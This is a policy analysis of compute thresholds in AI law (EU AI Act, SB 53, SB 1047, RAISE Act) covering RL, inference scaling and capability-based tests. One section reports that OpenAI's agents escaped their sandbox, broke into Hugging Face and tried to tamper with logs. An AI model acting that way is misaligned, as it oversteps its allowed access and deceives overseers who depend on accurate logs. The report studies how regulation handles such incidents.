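Distillation requires a teacher model, so it is very good at spreading existing abilities but less obviously good at producing new ones. This partly supports *Transformer*'s argument that the largest training runs will show new dangers first. A compute threshold could alert regulators when an ability first appears but miss most of the models that have it a year or two later.

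### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the most visible reason that training compute now predicts a model's capabilities less well. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute, because scaling laws describe pre-training, and fine-tuning usually added very little to total compute. Within a year, OpenAI had released o1 and o3, whose main advance came from reinforcement learning that taught them to reason at length before answering.

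Kaplan set the pre-training loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. IT之家 gives these figures:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their ability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had by far the best pre-training of the four models but ranks third in ability. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is the stronger model, and a limit based on pre-training compute would probably have done the same. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

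Pachocki's own figures are consistent with this. He lists as a drawback of loss that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, so almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training and reasoning. The measurements are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI tested on a fairly small amount of text. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, also suspects that OpenAI's method of measuring loss may have distorted the shape of the curve. However, it would take a large distortion to explain a gap of 22 points.

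This problem may partly go away. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimates from OpenAI's published charts for o1 that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute improved scores about as much as letting the model think 100 times longer. Developers could afford the early increases because they had started from very little. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, as xAI indicated it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run more than five times as expensive. Total compute should then begin to reflect reinforcement learning again. The EU and California both count reinforcement-learning compute, and on this point their rules have held up better than Heim and Koessler's advice.

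### More computing at the time of use

A user can also get better results from a finished model by using more inference compute, either to let it reason for longer or to have it try many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system in one attempt out of 100. With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%, as long as the attempts are independent. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens on a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, all 300 require about 2.2 × 10^17 operations. That is less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train the model, and the training total doesn't include it.

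Generating many answers and picking one that works requires a quick way to recognise success. A hacker can run a piece of attack code and see whether it works. Someone trying to grow a virus may need weeks to find out whether one set of instructions works, so having 300 sets may be of little use. Extra inference compute therefore probably weakens the link between training compute and danger more for hacking than for biology.

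Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that three things shift ability from training to the time of use: longer reasoning or repeated attempts, software that gives a model tools and a memory, and methods of shrinking models to run on home computers. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines what the leading models can do, and that laws based on it do not cover inference. In one example, an ability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. Ansari presents this hundredfold reduction as a possibility, not a measurement, and it would surely vary by task.

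Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes two cases with quite different consequences. In one, developers leave most of the extra computing until the model is used, so what it can do depends on how much each customer spends. Ord thinks this would derail governance based on training thresholds. It would also be reassuring in one respect, because a thief or terrorist with a copy of the model would still need a great many chips to get the best out of it.

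In Ord's other case, the developer uses the extra inference compute inside the company. It runs a model for a long time on many problems, trains the model to give the resulting answers quickly, and repeats the process with the improved model. Every user then gets the benefit with little inference compute. The EU's count would include at least some of the compute used in this process.

Adding inference compute to the threshold, as *Transformer* suggested, would be awkward. A popular chatbot uses an enormous amount of it to answer ordinary questions, so the total would mostly measure popularity. Compute per task would be a better guide to ability, but the user chooses it after release. A regulator can more easily require developers to test a model with a lot of inference compute, since a test that allows one quick attempt may miss what a patient attacker would find.

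### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against using training compute as a proxy for capability in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and performance is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds are unlikely to reduce risk. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates that much smaller models soon outperformed, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, released seven months later. The standard formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for the Llama model, less than a fifth as much.

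Hooker also stressed that better data, fine-tuning, access to tools and longer reasoning improve models but add little to their total training compute. She doubted that anyone could justify a particular threshold, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. No released model was known to have reached 10^26 when the American government chose it, so the threshold was a guess about future models. If legislators used compute at all, she wanted thresholds that adjust automatically and are used alongside other indicators of risk.

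Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant challenges but had misjudged what thresholds are for and had described the existing rules inaccurately. The American order and the AI Act mainly use compute to decide which developers must report and test, not as a full measurement of risk, and a crude measure may be good enough for that. The Falcon example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both models were below the thresholds and well behind the best models of their time. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models doesn't need to rank mid-range models correctly.

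*Transformer* replied that, whatever happened among smaller models, the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. It described GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 as roughly equal in ability and similar in compute. This was the best answer available in 2024, but within months the pattern was no longer reliable. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had a lower AECI score than the company's earlier and much smaller o1.

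Hooker was right that the relationship between training compute and capability would not stay stable, and Pachocki's admission that nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which loss supports her doubts about choosing a compute threshold. Her critics were right that a threshold used as a first filter can tolerate a lot of error. But the errors that have become common since 2024 are mostly false negatives, in which a strong model uses too little training compute to cross the threshold and so never gets the later evaluation. Heim and Koessler foresaw that pre-training might come to matter less, but they expected the change to be gradual, and it took about a year.

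### Compute estimates for 2025 and 2026 models

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even with post-training included. OpenAI had not published either total. GPT-5 was clearly the better model, and each earlier model in the main GPT series had taken much more compute than the one before. Epoch attributed the drop to reinforcement learning on a smaller model, which it said had become the quickest way to improve because OpenAI was still spending relatively little on it and could increase the amount fast. Epoch expected this to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute again.

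Sam McCandlish's statement of 4 December 2026 carries more weight because it came from inside a leading company. In a post on X, he said that "Most of the Claude models we released this year" used less than 10^26 FLOP. He gave no total for any model and did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, he said in a later post that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. If so, a large hidden programme of reinforcement learning cannot explain the low totals. Distillation still might, because nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company included the compute for any teacher models.

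McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, IT之家 reports. He also thinks outsiders have generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses. For example, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, the work of some 50,000 H100 chips. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov halved the number of chips and cut his estimate of the active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator who relies on public estimates will often put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

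Nesov thinks that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably did exceed 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 may have too. If so, the threshold would cover these models but miss several others that were among the best in the world when they came out.

McCandlish also said that reliance on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That would mean the research model mainly responsible for the break-in was trained with less compute than that. But he acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so the claim needs confirmation from OpenAI. His figures for Anthropic's own models are easier to accept because he used them to argue for a lower threshold, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Disclosing them also promotes the company's efficiency, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have had good reason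 to withhold them.

### A fixed line and a moving frontier

The same evidence shows that compute still matters. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, and Epoch's researchers attributed the improvement mainly to a much larger pre-training run. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's rapid gains in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. Better methods multiply the value of compute, so a company with both the methods and the chips will usually beat one with only the methods. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then are three times as efficient. On those figures, building an equally good model would still take 10^26 operations, which very few companies can afford.

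Training totals don't record the compute that researchers use to try out ideas, though the successful ideas make later training runs cheaper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's research had sped up over the past year and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) argues that AI's share falls below half after allowing for the extra chips that Anthropic would have wanted for experiments. It assumes that progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. On that assumption, ten times as many chips for experiments would make progress about 2.8 times as fast with no additional human or AI researchers.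 Tadepalli takes this as a reason to restrict research compute. The EU's count leaves out exploratory experiments, so a company could greatly expand them without bringing any model closer to the threshold.

The evidence does undermine the use of a fixed amount of compute to mark the frontier. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since President Biden's order of October 2023, a developer could by October 2026 match a 10^26 model from 2023 with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold. A new run of just under 10^26 operations would be equivalent to one of about 2.7 × 10^27 in 2023, far more than anyone had used at that time. McCandlish's disclosure is therefore unsurprising, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model as efficiency improves.

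Training compute above 10^26 operations still shows that a developer is rich and that its model is probably strong. Falling below that threshold used to be fairly good evidence that a model was behind the leaders, but by the end of 2026 it no longer was.

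## How laws use compute thresholds and where they set the number

A compute threshold that marked the frontier when lawmakers chose it can be out of date within a year or two. How much this matters depends on the rest of the law. Some laws let officials change the threshold or cover a dangerous model that falls below it, while others leave both decisions to the legislature. The duties these laws impose also range from a short report to a yearly outside audit.

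### The main laws and bills

California, New York and Illinois all use the same compute threshold in their laws. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever it is based, which covers practically every major AI company in the world. The article describes the three laws together as effectively a national framework.

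| Law or bill | Training compute above | Second condition | Main duties | Who can change the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | In force; the AI Office can enforce it |
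| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | Secretary of Commerce | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, outside audits, incident reports | A state agency, from 2027 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
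| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | The Legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports | Fixed in the statute | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Only large developers need audits | Much the same as California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Fixed in the statute | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |

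President Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained on biological data. Models that learn from DNA or protein sequences can be powerful in their own field with far less compute than a chatbot needs. A hundred chips as fast as the H100 could perform 10^23 operations in under two weeks. None of the three state laws has a similar provision, and SB 53 covers only foundation models trained on broad data, so it probably wouldn't apply to a specialised biological model of any size.

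A recent executive order by President Trump sets no compute threshold. According to Mondaq, it creates a voluntary scheme for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models belong in it. This definition can't go out of date, but a developer planning a training run can't tell from the order whether the scheme will apply. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would impose mandatory requirements, but the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes that none has become law.

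### How the EU procedure works

The AI Act uses compute as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that any general-purpose model above the compute threshold has these capabilities.

Suppose a company estimates that a planned training run will take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will cross the threshold, which normally means before training begins. It may submit arguments with the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the company must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

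Such arguments should become easier to make as the leading models improve. A model trained with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the largest in the world in 2023. By the end of 2026 it might be well behind the leaders, and would then no longer have high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them. But the word "exceptionally" suggests that lawmakers did not expect the Commission to excuse dozens of models a year in this way.

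The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, number of users and market reach. The Act presumes that market reach is high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

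Designation lets the EU correct false negatives, which are highly capable models that fall below the compute threshold. For example, DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the threshold's training compute, but the Commission could designate it if it found that the model's capabilities equalled those of the leading models. Developers of models below the threshold have no duty to notify the Commission, so officials depend on published benchmarks, the scientific panel and any information they think to request to find these models.

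The Commission can change the number itself by adopting a delegated act, which lets it amend parts of a law without the full legislative process. It must consult experts from the member states, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. The Commission could raise the threshold to stop covering models that are no longer among the most advanced, lower it to cover more efficient models, or add benchmarks to it.

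As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold from 10^25. Mondaq still gave that figure after Illinois enacted its law in July, and press reports about Mistral's Large 4 used it in the autumn. The threshold applies only to general-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk, although Mondaq describes it as the threshold for general-purpose models. Other general-purpose models have lighter duties.

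### California's fixed definition

SB 53 has no comparable procedure. It defines a frontier model by the 10^26 figure alone. A developer can't exempt a model above the threshold by arguing that it is harmless, and no agency can designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the duties and penalties that come with crossing the threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its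 models. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so a company that has crossed the threshold once doesn't have to publish one for every model it releases. If Sam McCandlish's disclosure is accurate, SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to publish reports for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The European Commission could designate a capable model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but California would need a new law to cover it.

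An earlier draft, which the California State Assembly was considering in July 2025, would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation (California State Assembly, 2025). Legislators later removed that power. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, one of several changes that a September analysis by the Assembly describes as responses to opponents' concerns. Under the final bill, the Department of Technology can only advise the Legislature on whom the law should cover.

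This does not fit well with the advice that California had commissioned. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study on which much of SB 53 is based, recommended that policymakers be able to change the thresholds over time, including the measure itself if necessary. The Department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Under the law, it should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is harder for outsiders to verify.

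*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says that deciding which companies to cover is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. New York and Illinois have already followed California's model, so an error in how California defines the covered companies could carry over into their laws.

Keeping the number in the statute, however, lets developers know where they stand and prevents officials from quietly extending the law to a company that has fallen out of favour or exempting one with powerful friends. Concern about this kind of discretion has already come up over the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would turn much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act into national law. According to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, one early critic accepted that the bill would not kill open-source AI but condemned it anyway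 because a regulator could move its thresholds. thezvi replies that no bill can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that officials will never restrict an open model. The EU's procedure partly addresses both views, since the Commission can act quickly but elected representatives and national governments can stop it.

Light duties also make a rigid definition more tolerable, because its errors do less harm. AEI defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

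### Newsom's objection to SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required considerably more of developers than SB 53. They would have had to be able to shut their models down completely and to follow strict safety and security protocols, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. The drafts published by the California Legislature also required them to give the Attorney General a statement of compliance and, on request, an outside auditor's full report. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticised the bill, while Elon Musk supported it.

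Industry opponents mostly complained that the bill would hold back innovation. Newsom raised a different objection to the threshold in his September 2024 veto message, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how models were used. It would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting or for an important decision. The message may not give all his reasons, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry.

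Supporters of the bill had a strong reply to the industry: small developers would have had no duties for the models they trained. The bill would have covered a model only if training it took both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have met the cost condition at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the cost condition would have raised the effective threshold to about 5.7 × 10^26 by 2028 without any amendment to the law.

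The supporters' reply that the bill left small developers alone doesn't address Newsom's worry that it missed dangerous small models. A lower threshold would have eased his concern but made the industry's complaint more justified. The better answer to Newsom is that a legislature that regulates the largest models can still set separate rules for specialised ones, as Biden's order did for models trained on biological data.

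A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It imposes lighter duties, but it still excludes the small, specialised models he had in mind, so the risk of a false sense of security is just as great.

### How many models the thresholds cover

At the end of 2023, just after EU negotiators had settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, only four known models exceeded it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch AI figures showing that about 30 models exceeded it by April 2025, and that two had exceeded 10^26. In June 2025, Epoch counted more than 30 models above 10^25.

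Kumar and Manning forecast how much further the numbers will rise. They used data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and made four main assumptions:

1. The total compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. One forecast gave 3.4-fold and the historical data gave 6.3-fold, and they gave the lower figure three times as much weight.
2. Developers use 40% of the total to train the models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other work.
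3. The largest training run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute, with the lower part of that range more likely.
4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest take about 90% of the training compute, those between ten and a hundred times smaller take about 9%, and so on.

Their program then picked models at random in each size group until it had used up that group's compute, and counted how many were above each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times. The table gives the median result, followed in brackets by the range that contained 90% of the results. The first three rows count all models released up to the end of the year, while the last row counts only that year's new models.

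| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far (new models only) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above each fixed threshold grows faster every year. By median estimates, about 22 new models passed 10^25 in 2025, and about 48 will do so in 2028. A regulator that can properly examine 20 models a year would then have to hire more staff, examine each model less carefully, or reduce the requirements for most of them. Kumar and Manning recommend preparing for this by lightening the duties for less risky models, expanding the regulator, or exempting some models.

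When Kumar and Manning applied their method to the years 2020 to 2023, the true counts always fell within their 90% ranges, but this is a weak test because they had built the method on data from the same years. The end of 2024 is a better test. Their median estimate was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch had found 24.

The forecast covers a different set of models from those the EU will regulate. It includes Chinese models not offered in Europe, and image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. It leaves out companies that take on a provider's duties by modifying somebody else's model. Because it is based on a database of notable models, its medians are probably too low for the smaller sizes.

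Kumar and Manning's medians may well be too high for the higher thresholds. Mondaq wrote in 2026 that only a handful of models had passed 10^26 operations, and quoted a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is 24. They assume that developers will keep putting nine-tenths of their training compute into models close in size to the largest. If a prominent developer like Anthropic trained most of its 2026 releases with less than 10^26 operations, that assumption may already be wrong, but we would need figures from several more developers to be sure.

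### A threshold that moves with the largest model

The last row of the table suggests an alternative, a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used for the largest model so far. If the fraction is one tenth and the largest model took 10^27 operations to train, the threshold is 10^26. When somebody trains a model with five times as much compute, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26.

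A rough calculation shows why the number of covered models stays so steady. Suppose the largest run takes 16% of a year's training compute, a typical value in Kumar and Manning's model, and all runs within a factor of ten of it together take 90%. If the sizes of these models are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the average model uses about 0.39 times the compute of the largest, or just over 6% of the year's total. Dividing 90% by this average gives 14 or 15 models. Total compute cancels out, so the count would be the same even if the total grew a hundredfold. It changes only if compute becomes more or less concentrated in the largest runs.

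This is convenient for a regulator with a fixed budget, but a developer could find it hard to know whether a planned run was covered. The answer would depend on the size of a competitor's largest run, which is usually secret. Kumar and Manning's version partly solves this problem, since the regulator would record the size of the largest model and use it for all training over the next three months. The regulator would need reliable figures from developers, because even careful public estimates can be wrong by a factor of three.

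One company's decision could also change other developers' duties. If a very rich developer did a training run ten times larger than any before it, the threshold would rise tenfold, and the rules might stop applying to all its competitors at once, even though their models were no safer than before.

Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. The second view has some merit, because once many models have an ability, defenders have those models too, and one more adds little risk. But a model that can help someone make a virus doesn't become harmless when a rival trains a bigger one. For dangers of that kind, a relative threshold would remove models from scrutiny just as they became cheap enough to spread.

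Improving efficiency makes this worse. The largest runs have grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a relative threshold would rise 16- to 25-fold in two years. If efficiency also improved threefold a year, a dangerous ability that initially required exactly the threshold amount of compute would require only a ninth as much after two years. A model could then have that ability with less than a hundredth of the compute needed to reach the new threshold.

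A regulator therefore has to keep raising the threshold to hold its workload steady, but keep lowering it to catch models with a particular ability. If the threshold stays fixed, the workload grows and more models with that ability fall below it. An amendable threshold like the EU's is useful only if officials have decided which goal to pursue.

### Anthropic, Sacks and the threshold of 10^25

The same disagreement arose in the United States in October 2026, when the former White House adviser David Sacks criticized on X a safety bill circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written. The draft would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks said that some of its ideas could be reasonable if applied only to true frontier companies, but that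 the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

In November he objected that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He also argued that safety rules have fixed costs, which a well-funded company can absorb more easily than a small rival, EconoTimes reports. A law that Anthropic helped to write could therefore strengthen Anthropic's position even if everyone involved wanted safer models.

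Sacks is right that start-ups can reach the 10^25 threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of that size cost about $7 million in 2024 and would cost about half that by late 2026. If the trend continued, it would cost under $1 million by 2030, and a fixed threshold could then cover a large part of Silicon Valley. It would also cover many models that posed no special danger.

However, his argument is much weaker if the law also takes the developer's size into account. If the main duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the heavier duties in SB 53 do, a start-up with a $3 million training run would have little reason to worry about a 10^25 threshold. It might still worry about passing the revenue limit later, but by then it could afford a compliance department.

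His figure of 10^27 also covers a few models at most. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that two models would exceed it by the end of 2026, and they thought there might be none. McCandlish disclosed that some of Anthropic's most advanced models took less than 10^26, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that leading models generally take 10^27. A threshold near 10^27 would exempt small companies, but probably also several of the world's strongest models.

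The proposed threshold also looks less severe when compared with Biden's. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since his order, a model must be somewhat more capable to cross Anthropic's threshold now than to cross Biden's in 2023. This comparison is rough, but it helps explain the disagreement over the number. Sacks compares it with today's largest models and finds it far too low, while its defenders can compare it with the abilities that first worried legislators and find it about where it has always been.

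### SB 53 and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

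Snow's quoted remark doesn't mention compute. Snow may have meant the compute threshold, since McCandlish later blamed the 10^26 figure for leaving the incident outside regulation, but another explanation would have been sufficient on its own.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. According to National Law Review's summary, a loss of control counts if it results in death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. Under state law, a catastrophic risk means an event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, and nothing suggests damage on that scale.

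The law also covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. This provision fits the incident more closely, because the agents had tried to tamper with logs. However, the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the statute excludes behaviour that the developer's test was designed to bring out. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

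All these categories apply only to frontier models. If the research model mainly responsible for the attack took less than 10^26 operations to train, as McCandlish's remark implies, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report what that model did even if somebody had been hurt. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made the attack reportable, because it also fell outside the law's definition of an incident. Broadening the definition alone might not have been enough either.

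This complicates the claim that SB 1047 would have done better. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, thinks Newsom should have signed it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The bill did define safety incidents more broadly, including cases where a model acted without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of serious harm. But its compute threshold was also 10^26, at least until 2027, so if the model was too small for SB 53, it would probably have been too small for SB 1047.

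OpenAI has asked California to fill part of the gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. That description closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. But the proposal still refers to "frontier models", so unless legislators also changed the definition, it might not cover the next model involved in such an attack either.

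Newsom ordered a review in September, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Government Operations Agency's 85-page report came out on 18 November. L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) says the report recommends extending the disclosure rules to losses of control such as the one at OpenAI. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

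Neither CalMatters' list of recommendations nor the main ones announced by the Governor of California includes a new compute threshold. They address the narrow definition of an incident much more directly than model size. But the proposed baseline standards are for "all AI companies". If this is taken literally, the most basic duties would apply regardless of compute, and a company with one small model would have to pay for independent testing. Legislators may well prefer to exempt such companies, and would then need some kind of threshold. The report already distinguishes developers of large AI systems, who would have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency.

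One recommendation would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. SB 53's threshold counts this compute only when it is part of training a particular model. With the disclosure, the state would learn about a company whose systems were designing their successors, even if no single training run was unusually large. Officials would also learn about the pace of research without presuming that any model was dangerous.

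California can also sue a company that had no duty to report. The L.A. Times reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the week the recommendations came out, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A lawsuit can address harm that a compute threshold missed, but only months later and after the state has found out.

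From 7 December, legislators could introduce bills based on the report. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, according to CalMatters. Whether to keep the 10^26 threshold is a separate decision, and the Department of Technology's advice on it is due less than four weeks after 7 December.

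## Tests based on what a model can do

A capability threshold applies safeguards or legal duties to any model that can do a particular dangerous thing, such as breaking into a well-defended computer system without human help. It doesn't matter how much compute the developer used. In principle, such a threshold covers an efficient model that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train and leaves out a large but harmless one. AI companies have had capability thresholds in their own safety policies since 2023, and in 2026 the US government began work on a secret one.

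### From a harmful task to a safeguard

The process usually has five steps:

1. Name a harmful task and work out which ability would make it much easier.
2. Choose tests for that ability, from automatically graded exercises to projects run by experts.
3. Run the tests with enough effort to bring the ability out, giving the model suitable tools, plenty of time and many attempts.
4. Compare the results with the level in the policy.
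5. Apply the safeguards for that level, or hold the model back until they are ready.

Choosing which tasks to test leaves some abilities out. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. It therefore doesn't track an ability that nobody can yet measure, however dangerous that ability might be.

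In the third step, testers must try about as hard as a determined attacker would, usually using a version of the model with fewer restrictions than the public one.

Comparing the results with the level is mostly a matter of judgement, because tests produce scores and the companies describe their levels in words. Somebody has to decide, for example, what score on a set of hacking exercises indicates that a model poses a serious threat to a power company.

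### OpenAI's cyber levels, February to September 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm. It has two levels for hacking, High and Critical. Both refer to zero-day exploits, which are attacks using flaws the software's makers don't yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems from a distance, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites | Develop zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened critical systems with no human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal |
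| First model | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Main changes for users | The model refuses clearly malicious requests, and monitors divert suspicious ones to a weaker model | Stronger refusals, and monitors that can stop the model's own unauthorised actions |
| Main changes during development | OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest | Isolated test environments, tighter network access, and monitoring whenever the model uses tools |

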